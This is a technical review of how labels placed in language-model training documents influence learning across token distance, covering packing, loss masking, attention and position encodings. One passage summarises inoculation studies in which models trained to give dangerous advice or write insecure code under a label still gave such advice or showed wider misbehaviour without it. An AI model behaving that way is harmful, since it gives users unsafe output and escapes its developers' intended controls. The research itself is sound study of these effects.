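# How far an annotation's influence reaches across a training document

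## Labels, content and distance in a training document

Many of the documents used to train large language models carry labels. A label, or annotation, is text or a mark that someone adds to a document to give information about its content, such as its source, quality, truth or harmfulness. Developers add labels hoping that a model will treat the labelled content differently from the rest. Whether it does may depend on where the label is, since a warning at the top of a long page can be thousands of words away from the last sentence.

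A hypothetical training document has two lines: the label "Source: unverified forum post" and the content "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1911." A developer trains a model on this document and millions of others, and a user later asks when the Harrow Bridge opened, without including the label. The model might answer "1911" with no qualification, or it might say that an unverified post gives that date. It might also fail to produce the date because it learned to write that sentence only after that label. The outcome may change again if five thousand tokens of other text separate the label from the sentence.

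### How a model trains on a document

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really does come next:

loss at position i = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The loss at "1911" is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the sum of the losses. Only the weights remain after training, so the model cannot look up whether a claim in the document had a label.

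In the formula, each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. A model draws on other tokens through attention, and causal attention restricts each token to those before it. A label can therefore affect the prediction of "1911" if it is above the sentence about the bridge, but not if it is below.

Every token also enters this calculation in two ways, which Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the target role and the context role in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. In the target role, the model learns to predict the token, and in the context role, it learns to use the token to predict what follows. A token's own loss covers only its target role, while its effect as context appears in the losses of later tokens.

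Models train on a limited stretch of text at a time, called the training window. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from pretraining data, defines such a chunk as a sequence of tokens that the model processes independently in a training step. Attention in one window can't reach text in another, so one window can influence another only through the model's weights.

Documents rarely fit a window exactly, so developers pack them, joining short documents into one sequence and cutting those that run over the edge. *SkyLadder* (2025) describes a packed window as a chain of documents in which the first and last may be incomplete. Packing creates a risk for labels even when documents are short. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that under ordinary causal attention, a token can draw on an unrelated earlier document in the same window.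 Tokens in an encyclopedia article could then draw on the words "unverified forum post" from the document before it.

The usual remedy is a document mask, which confines attention to tokens of the same document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found that blocking attention across documents made training 25 percent faster for a 1.6-billion-parameter model and improved its benchmark results. Some developers deliberately allow attention across documents. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers allowed attention between documents in different languages within a window, so that the model could learn correspondences between the languages. With labelled data, this choice also determines how far a label's influence can extend beyond its own document.

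### Before the text, after it, or outside it

Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of the sum of losses, so the model isn't trained to predict them but still reads them as context for later tokens. This is routine in chat training. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) keeps the user's messages and the system's instructions as context but applies the loss only to the assistant's replies.

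In conditional training, a label comes before the content. The model predicts each token of the content given the label, and so learns what sort of text follows which label. Gao and colleagues put a web address in front of each document and computed the loss only over the document's tokens, because early trials had shown that training on the label tokens slightly hurt later performance.

When the same label comes after the content, the model has to predict it, which in the example means producing "unverified forum post" from the sentence about the bridge. No prediction inside that sentence can use the label. The label can still change how the model represents the sentence, because training adjusts the weights to favor representations that make the label easier to predict, such as those that capture what kind of text this is. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) masked the loss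 on the label when it came first and trained on it when it came last.

A label can also be stored outside the text, in a separate file or a database column, where the model never reads it. The training pipeline uses it to select which tokens to train on, for instance by dropping a document or masking the loss on one passage. Such a label is not in the token sequence, so its distance from the content can't be measured in tokens.

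An experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows how much it can matter whether an annotation acts through the loss or through the input. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training corpus with wrong tokens that a small language model had picked to fit the preceding text, and they kept an exact record of the corrupted positions. In one run they used this record to mask the loss on the wrong tokens. In the other they kept every loss and used the record to add a learned reliability flag to each token's input representation, where later predictions could use it. They measured damage as the increase in prediction loss on unseen clean text.

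Masking recovered none of the damage. The result was slightly worse than with no mask for GPT-2 and level for SmolLM2. The flag recovered 39 percent of the damage with GPT-2 and 41 percent with SmolLM2. After masking, every later token still had the wrong word in its context, with nothing to mark it as wrong. The finding applies to errors that read plausibly. Random replacement tokens did more of their harm as targets, and masking removes them from that role. The researchers also knew the exact position of every corrupted token, whereas a real pipeline would have to estimate these positions.

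### Four meanings of distance

In its simplest sense, distance is the number of tokens between a label and the content it qualifies. In the two-line document, it is close to zero. If the sentence about the bridge came at the end of a long forum thread, the distance could be several thousand tokens.

People may also be thinking of whether the label comes before or after the claim. Moving "unverified forum post" from the line above the claim to the line below it barely changes the token count, but the model then learns to predict the label from the claim instead of the claim from the label. Under causal attention, that difference matters more than adding or removing a few hundred tokens of distance.

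A label's influence also depends on whether it shares a training window with the content. The model can use a label in the same window, though it may not, and it loses all access to the label if a cut separates the two. A claim 200 tokens from its label may therefore be cut off from it, while a claim 4,000 tokens away may still be in the same window.

The remaining sense is repetition. If a developer restates a label every 500 tokens, no content is much more than 500 tokens past the latest copy. Repetition also exposes the model to the label more often, so if an experiment adds copies and finds a stronger effect, the cause could be closeness or frequency. One way to separate the two would be to keep the number of copies fixed and change their positions.

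### A 12,000-token document with one label

Suppose a document has 12,000 tokens of text with a 10-token label at the top, and the training window is 4,096 tokens. If the document starts at the beginning of a window, the first window holds the label and 4,086 tokens of text, the second holds 4,096 tokens, and the third holds the remaining 3,818. Only the first window contains the label, so the model trains on about a third of the text with the label in context and on the rest exactly as if the document had no label.

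The label covers one third of the text at best, when the document begins at the start of a window. When a pipeline joins documents end to end and cuts at fixed intervals, a document can begin anywhere in a window. If this one begins 3,000 tokens in, the label covers 1,086 tokens of text before the cut. Averaged over all starting points, the label covers about 17 percent of the text.

| Arrangement | Text predicted with the label in view | Share of text | Farthest text from its label |
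|---|---|---|---|
| One label at the top; document starts a 4,096-token window | 4,086 tokens | 34% | about 4,100 tokens |
| One label at the top; document starts 3,000 tokens into the window | 1,086 tokens | 9% | about 1,100 tokens |
| A copy of the label at the top of every 4,096-token window | 12,000 tokens | 100% | about 4,100 tokens |
| One label at the top; a 16,384-token window holds the whole document | 12,000 tokens | 100% | about 12,000 tokens |
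| One label at the end; 4,096-token windows | none | 0% | not applicable |

Copying the label into each window adds 20 tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the document, and puts all of the text in a window with the label. Fan and colleagues, who trained with 4,096-token windows, attached the label to every piece of a split document. A longer window can also hold the label and all of the text, but the last paragraph is then about 12,000 tokens from the label, and the model may not use a label that far back. If the split document has a single label at the end, the model has to predict it from the last 3,808 tokens, without the text in the first two windows.

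The mismatch grows with document length. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, calculated that an 8,192-token window splits *Moby-Dick* into 35 fragments. A note at the front of the novel would share a window with less than 3 percent of it.

Current practice has reduced this problem but not removed it. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on windows of 16K tokens. The developers join documents and cut them, keep attention within each document, and shuffle the pieces of long documents apart so that no single document dominates neighbouring batches. The model may therefore train on the last piece of a labelled document well before the piece that carries the label. In midtraining, a later and shorter stage, the developers use windows of 32K tokens and then 512K, which is enough for all of *Moby-Dick*. At this stage they keep documents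 whole and discard those that do not fit.

Separating text from its context can harm a model even when no label is involved. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news report cut in two, so that a summary mentions "Monday morning" in a window where nothing supports the date. A model that trains on enough such fragments learns to state things its context does not contain. Models trained on documents packed to avoid needless cuts did 16.8 percent better, in relative terms, on tests of following the given context. The experiments did not test labels, but a label is also context that a cut can remove.

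They also analysed a toy case that carries over well to labels. A sequence starts with a random bit, and each later bit copies the first one with probability p. One model trains on full sequences, and another trains on sequences missing their first bit, so it never learns that the opening position is special. If p is 0.9 and both models see a first bit of 1, the model trained on full sequences gives the next bit a 90 percent chance of being 1. The other treats the first bit as another noisy copy and gives 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²). The gap closes as more bits arrive, because together they reveal what the first bit was, and it closes faster when p is high.

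If the first bit stands for a label, p measures how clearly the rest of the text indicates that label. A broad parody loses little when a cut removes the word "satire", because every paragraph shows that it is satire. But when a cut removes the label from a false date in a sober sentence, it removes the only sign that the date is wrong.

### With the label present and with the label absent

A label can change a model's behaviour whether or not the label appears in the prompt, and the two cases need to be measured separately. The user who asked about the Harrow Bridge wrote a prompt without the label, as most users do.

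Results in the two settings can differ widely. Gao and colleagues trained one model with a web address on every document. Tested without addresses, it averaged 50.3 on ten benchmark tasks, against 55.7 for a model that had never trained with them, because it had come to depend on the addresses. When they removed the addresses for the last tenth of training, the average rose to 56.7. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a drop of more than five points is hard to attribute to chance.

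*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) examined the same dependence with artificial languages. Each sentence followed one of 32 grammars, set by five two-way choices, and the label listed some or all of those choices. Half of the training sentences carried the label and half had blanks in its place. Models trained this way predicted text much better than models trained without labels when the test included the label, but no better on average when it didn't.

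Training with full labels hurt performance on short prompts, which the average did not show. Given the first five tokens of a sentence to complete, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81 percent of the time, while the model trained with full labels never did. At 25 tokens the two were about equal, at 82 and 83 percent. The model trained with full labels had often received the grammar from the label, so it had become worse at working it out from a few words of text.

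Some developers train a model on unwanted behaviour under an explicit label so that the behaviour will not appear without the label. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token for this purpose. They first trained a model on documents describing the token as the sign of a special mode in which AI systems misbehave, and then trained it to give dangerous advice with the token in its instructions. When tested without the token, the model gave such advice in 21 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same instructions but had not been trained on the documents.

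Even without the token, prompts similar to those used in training brought back some of the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which describes a related method that uses ordinary sentences as labels, gives a clearer example. The researchers trained models to write insecure code under a prompt that called for bad behaviour, which largely kept the models from misbehaving elsewhere. But the instruction "You write secure code" was enough to bring back the wider misbehaviour.

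## Theory: how a label changes what is learned

### What the loss rewards

When a document has a label at the top, the loss on its content is

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | label, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a developer replaces the label on the Harrow Bridge document with "The next statement is false." The token after "opened in" is still "1911", so the loss still falls when the model makes "1911" more likely. The formula has no term for truth, so the warning is just more context for predicting the statement that follows it.

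A label can affect what a model learns because the model's predictions are conditional on it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given label and text in the training data. If the dates after the word "false" were random, a model could learn to spread its probability over many dates when it sees that label. Conditional training relies on this kind of learning.

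But the loss on this document depends only on what the model predicts with the label in context. Two models might both give "1911" a probability of 90 percent with the label, while without it one still gives 90 percent and the other gives 1 percent. They have the same loss at "1911", but would give very different answers to a user who asks about the bridge without the label. Whether training produces the first model or the second depends on the other documents and on how gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, divides each change among them.

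### A toy model of the division

A toy model, invented as an illustration and not taken from the literature, makes this division easy to calculate. Let the score for "1911" be

z = u + a·v

and let its probability be 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weight u is shared, so it acts whether or not the label is present. The weight v acts only through the label, and a is the attention that the model pays to the label, which stays fixed. Both weights start at zero, so "1911" starts at 50 percent.

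At each step, gradient descent moves u in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to "1911", and moves v in proportion to a(1 − p). The two weights therefore grow in a constant ratio, v = a·u, and the score becomes u + a²u. The label's share of the score is a²/(1 + a²). Attention is squared because it scales both how fast v grows and how much v adds to the score.

Suppose training stops when "1911" reaches 90 percent with the label in context. Removing the label leaves only u.

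| Attention to the label (a) | Label's share of the score | Probability with the label | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 90% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 90% | 89.95% |

At a = 0.05, the model learns the date almost as if there were no label. Even at a = 1, most of the learning carries over to prompts without the label. The weight v also ends up positive, so a label marking the statement as false makes the model slightly more likely to produce it.

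### Two labels that call for opposite text

The result changes if the training data contains a contrast. Suppose half of the documents are labeled "verified" and give the date as 1911, while the other half are labeled "unverified" and give another date. Each label has its own weight. The first group pushes u up and the second pushes it down by the same amount, so u stays at zero and the predicted date depends entirely on the label weights.

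The gap between the two scores then grows at a rate proportional to a², so it grows 100 times more slowly at a = 0.05 than at a = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one document of each kind per step, the model needs about 400 steps to reach 90 percent on both labels at a = 0.5, and about 40,000 steps at a = 0.05. Weak attention only delays the separation, but a real training run may end before it happens. The label weights must also grow ten times larger to make up for the weaker attention, and many training recipes penalize large weights.

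This contrast doesn't teach the model a default. With u at zero, the model gives each date a 50 percent probability when there is no label, so it would have to learn a default from unlabeled documents. The contrast also requires the same words to continue differently under different labels. Quality labels on millions of web pages may provide such examples for style, since good and bad pages often begin alike. A false claim that appears in one document under one warning doesn't, because there is no matching text under a different label.

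### Where real training differs

The toy model starts with a label that means nothing, but a pretrained model already associates many labels with certain kinds of text, which can reduce what the shared weight learns. If the label alone raises the continuation's probability to 90 percent before training, the first update to u is proportional to 0.1 instead of 0.5, so it is a fifth as large. *Inoculation Prompting* gives a similar explanation of why training under an instruction to misbehave limits misbehaviour elsewhere. The instruction narrows the gap between what the model already does and what the training data shows, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Only instructions whose meaning fitted the trait had this effect.

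A second 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, sketches the idea mathematically. It defines T(M, C) as the extent to which model M shows a trait in context C, and assumes that training moves the trait to a level set by the rewards or training labels, whatever the context. If a prompt already brings out the trait at that level, training does not increase it. In the experiments, prompts that drew out more of an unwanted behaviour before training left less of it afterwards.

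Most language models are trained with the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so in the toy model u and v would move by about the same amount. The label's share would then be a/(1 + a), which is 33 percent at a = 0.5 and 4.8 percent at a = 0.05. With contrasting labels, the separation would be ten times slower at the lower attention, compared with a hundred times slower under gradient descent. The exact percentages therefore mean little for a real model, but weaker attention reduces the label's share with both optimizers. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that the two optimizers can also lead to different kinds of solution. On a synthetic task, gradient descent led a small network to a simple linear rule, while Adam led it to a nonlinear rule closer to the best possible one.

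A network with nonlinear layers may rely on a faint label even less than the toy model suggests. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguished how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they called availability. They trained networks on synthetic data with two features. When both predicted the answer 90 percent of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was the worse predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it stronger.

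Linear models can also learn shortcuts. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes one trained on 1,000 examples that included a perfectly predictive feature. After 50,000 passes through the data, it still relied so much on an easier shortcut that it scored below chance on test data where the shortcut had changed. Neither of these experiments used a language model. If the result carries over, a distant warning would be a less available feature than the words next to the claim.

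### Learning to attend to a label

A real model has to learn to attend to the label. The closest published analogue of the toy model is the simplified model in *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), which has to predict an output from one relevant token in a sequence of T tokens. It must learn both where to attend and how to use the token there.

Attention starts out spread evenly over the T tokens, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of it. The weight that uses this token therefore learns slowly, at a rate proportional to 1/T, and attention gets no learning signal until that weight has moved. After that, more attention to the token makes the weight learn faster, and a better weight strengthens the signal to increase that attention. As a result, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

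The flat period grew almost in proportion to the length, T, and shrank almost in proportion to B, the number of copies of the relevant token. Doubling both, as a developer would by restating a label at fixed intervals in a document twice as long, left the flat period about the same. The effect was somewhat weaker in a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, where doubling the length made the flat period about 1.7 times as long. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent slowed learning considerably.

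In this task the relevant token is the only source of the answer, so the error stays large until the model finds it. In a labelled document, the model can also learn the answer through the shared route. If u has already made "1911" likely, little error remains to train the model to attend to the label.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) address distance more directly in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, where they ask how much text a model needs before it can benefit from a token n positions back. In their theory, the correlation between tokens at that distance must exceed the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√P with P training tokens. Correlations in ordinary text fall as n^(−β), so the text required grows as n^(2β). They measured β at 0.88 in a collection of simple stories and 0.94 in Wikipedia articles. At those values, using a token ten times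 farther back requires about 60 to 75 times as much text.

The experiments reached back only a few tens of tokens, so extending the rule to thousands is a guess. The rule also describes average words, which are less useful for predicting each other the farther apart they are. A source label may be as useful for predicting the last paragraph as the first. If so, its correlation with the text doesn't fade with distance, and this theory gives no reason why the model should need more data to use it later in the document.

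### Dilution in long contexts

Each attention head, one of many parallel units in a layer, gives every earlier token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, so as the context grows, more tokens share the same total. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved that no token can get more than e^δ/n of the attention, where n is the number of tokens and δ is the gap between the head's highest and lowest scores.

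In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the gap averaged 5.8 across heads on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. A head with that gap can give a single token at most about 8 percent of its attention at 4,000 tokens and 3 percent at 12,000. But the largest gap was 32.7, which sets no practical limit at any length in use today. An average head would therefore spread its attention thinly over a long document, while a few could still focus on a single label.

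*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the score gap an attention head needs to focus on one token grows only with the logarithm of the context length. To put half its attention on one token when all the others score equally, a head needs a gap of 8.3 in a 4,096-token context, 9.4 at 12,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million.

Dilution depends on how many tokens compete, not on the label's distance. A label 50 tokens back in a 12,000-token context competes with as many tokens as one at the top. Moving a label closer therefore doesn't remove dilution, though adding copies can offset it.

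### Position encodings

Distance affects attention scores through the position encoding, the part of a model that represents where tokens are. One kind, ALiBi, subtracts a fixed amount m from a score for every token of distance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that attention within one layer then falls exponentially, as e^(−m·distance). At m = 0.01, a label 100 tokens back keeps 37 percent of the weight it would otherwise have, and a label 1,000 tokens back keeps less than 0.01 percent.

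Many current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, whose effect is less certain. RoPE splits the vectors that a head compares into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with position. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest, in the original design, by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) restates an argument by RoPE's inventors that the rotations increasingly cancel out as distance grows, which lowers the largest possible score.

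This is an upper bound, and actual scores can behave quite differently below it. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that for any chosen distance, some pair of vectors gets its highest score at exactly that distance. For random vectors, the average score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay.

An attention head that favors one exact distance is of little use for a label, because the label at the top of a page is 10 tokens from one sentence and 10,000 from another. A head has to find the label by its content instead. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that under RoPE, a head's ability to favor a matching token over a random one weakens with distance, at a rate that depends on a setting called the base.

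Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B relies mostly on the slowest rotations, where the loss is mild. With the original base of 10,000, the slowest pair of dimensions turns by about 1.2 radians over 12,000 tokens, so a query and key that match perfectly on that pair keep 36 percent of their score. With a base of 500,000, as in Meta's Llama 3, the pair turns by 0.024 radians and they keep more than 99.9 percent. Wu and colleagues proved that decay from these slow rotations is much gentler than decay under ALiBi. This evidence gives little reason to expect that RoPE alone would stop a model with a large base from attending to a label a few thousand tokens away.

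### How layers favor early tokens

The results so far concern one layer. Models stack dozens, and a token can influence a later one through any chain of tokens between them. Wu and colleagues showed that this favors early tokens, because causal attention gives them more chains to the end of the text. With ALiBi in t layers, a token's total influence is proportional, up to constant factors, to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

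where x is the distance and the first factor counts the chains. Influence rises with distance at first, peaks at x = t/(eᵐ − 1), and then falls. With 32 layers and m = 0.01, the peak is about 3,200 tokens back. At m = 0.1 it is about 300.

Their model leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so let a token keep its own information. Without them, deep models would end up attending only to the first token, which real models don't do. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculated influence with and without residual connections for an untrained network in which each token attends evenly to all earlier ones. Without them, every position has equal influence on the last token after one layer, but after four layers a point 1 percent of the way into the text has nearly 300 times the influence of the midpoint. Residual connections add a sharp peak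 at the last token, which makes influence U-shaped across the text, with a weak middle.

An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network matched the prediction almost exactly, and removing RoPE made no difference. The trained version kept the U-shape but added spikes at the boundaries between document excerpts. It had learned during training to attend to particular places, which the untrained network does not do.

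Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) gave a similar account for trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. In their theory, causal attention favors early tokens, while residual connections and encodings such as ALiBi favor recent ones. They estimated how strongly each layer mixes information between tokens and used this to predict each position's influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the predictions were about 85 percent closer to measured influence than those of Wu and colleagues' attention-only theory.

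A label's influence therefore need not fall steadily with distance. Moving a label from the top of a document to the middle halves its distance from the last sentence but may put it where its influence is weaker. Chowdhury cautions that influence, as defined in the theory, does not directly measure whether a model retrieves information, and the first tokens of a text often attract attention whatever they mean.

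### Relaying through tokens in between

A model can also copy information onto a token closer to where it is needed. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this in Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, using short stories such as "John loves parties" followed by a question about John's mood. They replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a story with the opposite preference. Replacing the values at the words of the phrase weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 38 percent, and replacing only those at the comma after the phrase weakened it by 37 percent. The model had stored a summary of the phrase at the comma, which has no sentiment of its own.

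The model relied more on such summaries as distance grew. In a version with periods after the phrases, swapping the periods had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases when no irrelevant text came before the question, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of it did. A label such as "unverified" could travel the same way, leaving a trace on the punctuation of each sentence. But 22 tokens is a very short distance, and tracking sentiment is useful to models in many ways.

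Other studies have found relays in different tasks. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how models recognise a word split into several tokens. Corrupting all the middle tokens reduced the measure of recognition at the last token by up to 9 percent for three-token words and 21 percent for five-token words. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model that reads text and images had to name a letter in a picture. Sixteen attention heads carried a pointer to the right letter from an intermediate word to the final token. When the researchers blocked those heads, the model kept its answer in 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 99.8 percent when they blocked sixteen random heads.

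Relays can lose information. Some models restrict each layer to a sliding window of the latest W tokens, so L layers could in principle carry a signal across L × W tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the useful range stays proportional to W regardless of depth, because each step dilutes the signal and residual connections weaken it exponentially. With 32 layers and windows of 1,024 tokens, a label might in theory reach about 32,000 tokens, but its practical reach would be closer to one window than to 32.

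## Measurements of how models use distant text

In theory, a label can influence text thousands of tokens away, but its actual effect depends on what a model has learned to use. Researchers have studied this by recording attention weights, testing models on long inputs, and checking what models recall from different parts of their training documents. They have also estimated how much individual training examples, and the tokens within them, change a model's output.

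### Attention weight by distance

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures attention in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads. The measurements cover 102,400 token positions in 100 windows of 2,048 tokens. Sixty percent of all attention went to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start of the text, that receive heavy attention regardless of their content. Of the remaining 40 percent, about half went to the current token and the 64 before it, and less than a fifth (under 8 percent of all attention) went to content words at least 65 tokens back.

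Other models also favor nearby text. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this for Qwen2.5-7B and for a version of Llama 3 8B with a million-token context. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) ranked tokens by attention at each distance and found that GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 favored both nearby tokens and those at the greatest possible distance. Only the first token in a window can be that far from the last one, so the bias toward the most distant tokens probably reflects attention sinks.

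A label can affect a model even when attention to it is low, because the model can copy the label's meaning onto tokens closer to the text. Pythia, for example, stored a summary of a phrase on a comma.

### Attention sinks

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) examined 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. In all but the two lowest layers, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of attention on average and 83 percent in one layer.

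Attention to the first token transfers little information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this token has unusually small value vectors, which carry the information a head takes from a token. A head must distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is useful, and it can place the excess on a token with a small value vector with little effect on its output. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attending to the first token keeps a model from mixing too much information between tokens across many layers.

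An attention sink can form on a token that isn't a special start marker, and a label at the top of a document is often where it forms. The label's first token may then receive heavy attention unrelated to its meaning. Even differences in attention within a label can mislead. In pretraining runs that put a web address before each document, the part of the address that received the most attention gave no benefit on its own.

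Sinks also depend on the model's design. The gate in *Gated Attention* scales each head's output according to the current token, so a head can contribute almost nothing without a sink. The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the gated model also scored 58.8 on RULER, a set of long-context tests, at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 without the gate. A model can therefore use long text without attending heavily to the first token. This evidence comes from a 15-billion-parameter model and, according to the review, does not extend to the architectures and lengths now in use.

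### From attention to contribution

An attention weight measures how much one head draws from a token, not how much the prediction depends on that token. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, estimated that dependence with layer conductance, which tracks how the output responds to each position's internal values as the input changes from blank to real text. They slid a ten-word window along eight texts so that the same words appeared at every position.

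In the early layers of four models, the last two words accounted for about 30 to 40 percent of the importance, compared with 20 percent if all positions had counted equally. In the final layer, the last word accounted for nearly all of it. This is expected because a model computes its prediction from the last position, and by the final layer earlier words can affect the prediction only through what attention has already copied there. So the growing focus on recent positions doesn't mean that the model has discarded the earlier words.

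Scrambling the words barely changed these profiles, so they reflect the models more than the text. Content words, such as "unverified", had a larger share of their importance at the start of the window than function words did. But the main tests used ten words and the longest used 50, so they don't show what happens thousands of tokens from a label.

### Facts at the start, middle or end of a long input

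*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed that models used a relevant document less reliably when it was in the middle of a long prompt than at either end. For GPT-3.5, accuracy could fall by more than 20 points.

The effect is much smaller in current models on the same kind of test. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 questions per language. Each question followed 20 documents, only one of which answered it, and was tested with that document in five different places. In English, the gap between the best and worst places was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the others, including DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. Most models still did slightly better with the document at the start or end. With 500 questions, chance alone would produce a gap of a point or two between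 the best and worst places.

The gap also varied with language. In Arabic, it was above 6 points for both DeepSeek models but only 1.2 for GPT-5.2. Position had less effect when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. In a sample of 65 questions where reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2, the most common reason was that the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents when it answered without reasoning.

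Models still fail often on a different test. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a school math problem among filler text with worked solutions and tested nine recent models. When the problem was in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of context, a Qwen model solved 4 percent of the problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22 percent and Kimi k2.5 40 percent.

The researchers then added a second copy of the problem. When both copies were in the middle, Qwen stayed at 4 percent, while MiMo rose to 70 percent and Kimi to 92 percent. When the second copy was at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their accuracy with a single copy at the end. Both conditions used two copies, so comparing them separates the effect of position from that of repetition. Adding a copy at the end was less reliable at 64,000 tokens. Of four models with a measurable drop at that length, two recovered fully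 and two remained 10 and 12 points short. Each condition had only 50 problems, but the larger differences are well beyond chance.

The two tests probably give different results because Li and colleagues' question comes last and specifies what the model should look for. In the math test, the buried text is the task. A warning halfway through a document is more like the buried task, since no later text directs the model back to it.

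Researchers disagree about why models are weaker in the middle of a text. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the weakness to the demands of the training data. In their experiments, training on tasks that required recall over long stretches made models favor the start, training on tasks that required recent information made them favor the end, and training on both produced the U-shape. Chowdhury, who found a U-shape in untrained networks, followed one network through only its first 100 training steps and saw the middle weaken further relative to the end. The small gaps in Li and colleagues' results suggest that later training can largely compensate, at least when a question points to the right document.

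### Where a fact is in a training document

All of these tests put the text in the prompt and keep the model's weights fixed. A model that follows a warning 10,000 tokens earlier in its prompt may still learn the claim it warns about, without the warning, if it trains on the same document.

In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) show that a model can be much better at answering questions from text in its prompt than from text it was fine-tuned on. Llama 2 7B answered 90.6 percent of questions about recent films correctly when the relevant Wikipedia text was in the prompt. The best model they fine-tuned on those texts answered 50.8 percent correctly without them in the prompt.

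They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the summaries of 2,385 film articles, together with questions and answers about 1,785 of them. They then asked about 500 articles that the models had trained on but had seen no questions about. The results depended heavily on which sentence contained the answer:

| Model and training method | 1st sentence | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
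| 7B, standard | 40.9% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| 7B, with random input errors | 60.1% | 26.9% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| 70B, standard | 65.3% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 27.8% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| 70B, with random input errors | 70.8% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 39.5% | 38.0% | 36.0% |

To test whether position mattered apart from the difficulty of the facts, the researchers moved each article's first sentence to later positions, trained new models, and asked the same questions about it. Accuracy fell as the sentence moved closer to the end, so position mattered even for the same fact.

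The models had learned the documents, since they predicted the training articles almost perfectly when given the preceding text. But when the researchers tested the moved sentence without the text before it, the models predicted it worse the later it had appeared in the training article. They had learned the sentence partly as a continuation of what came before. The earlier sentences correspond to the label in the toy model.

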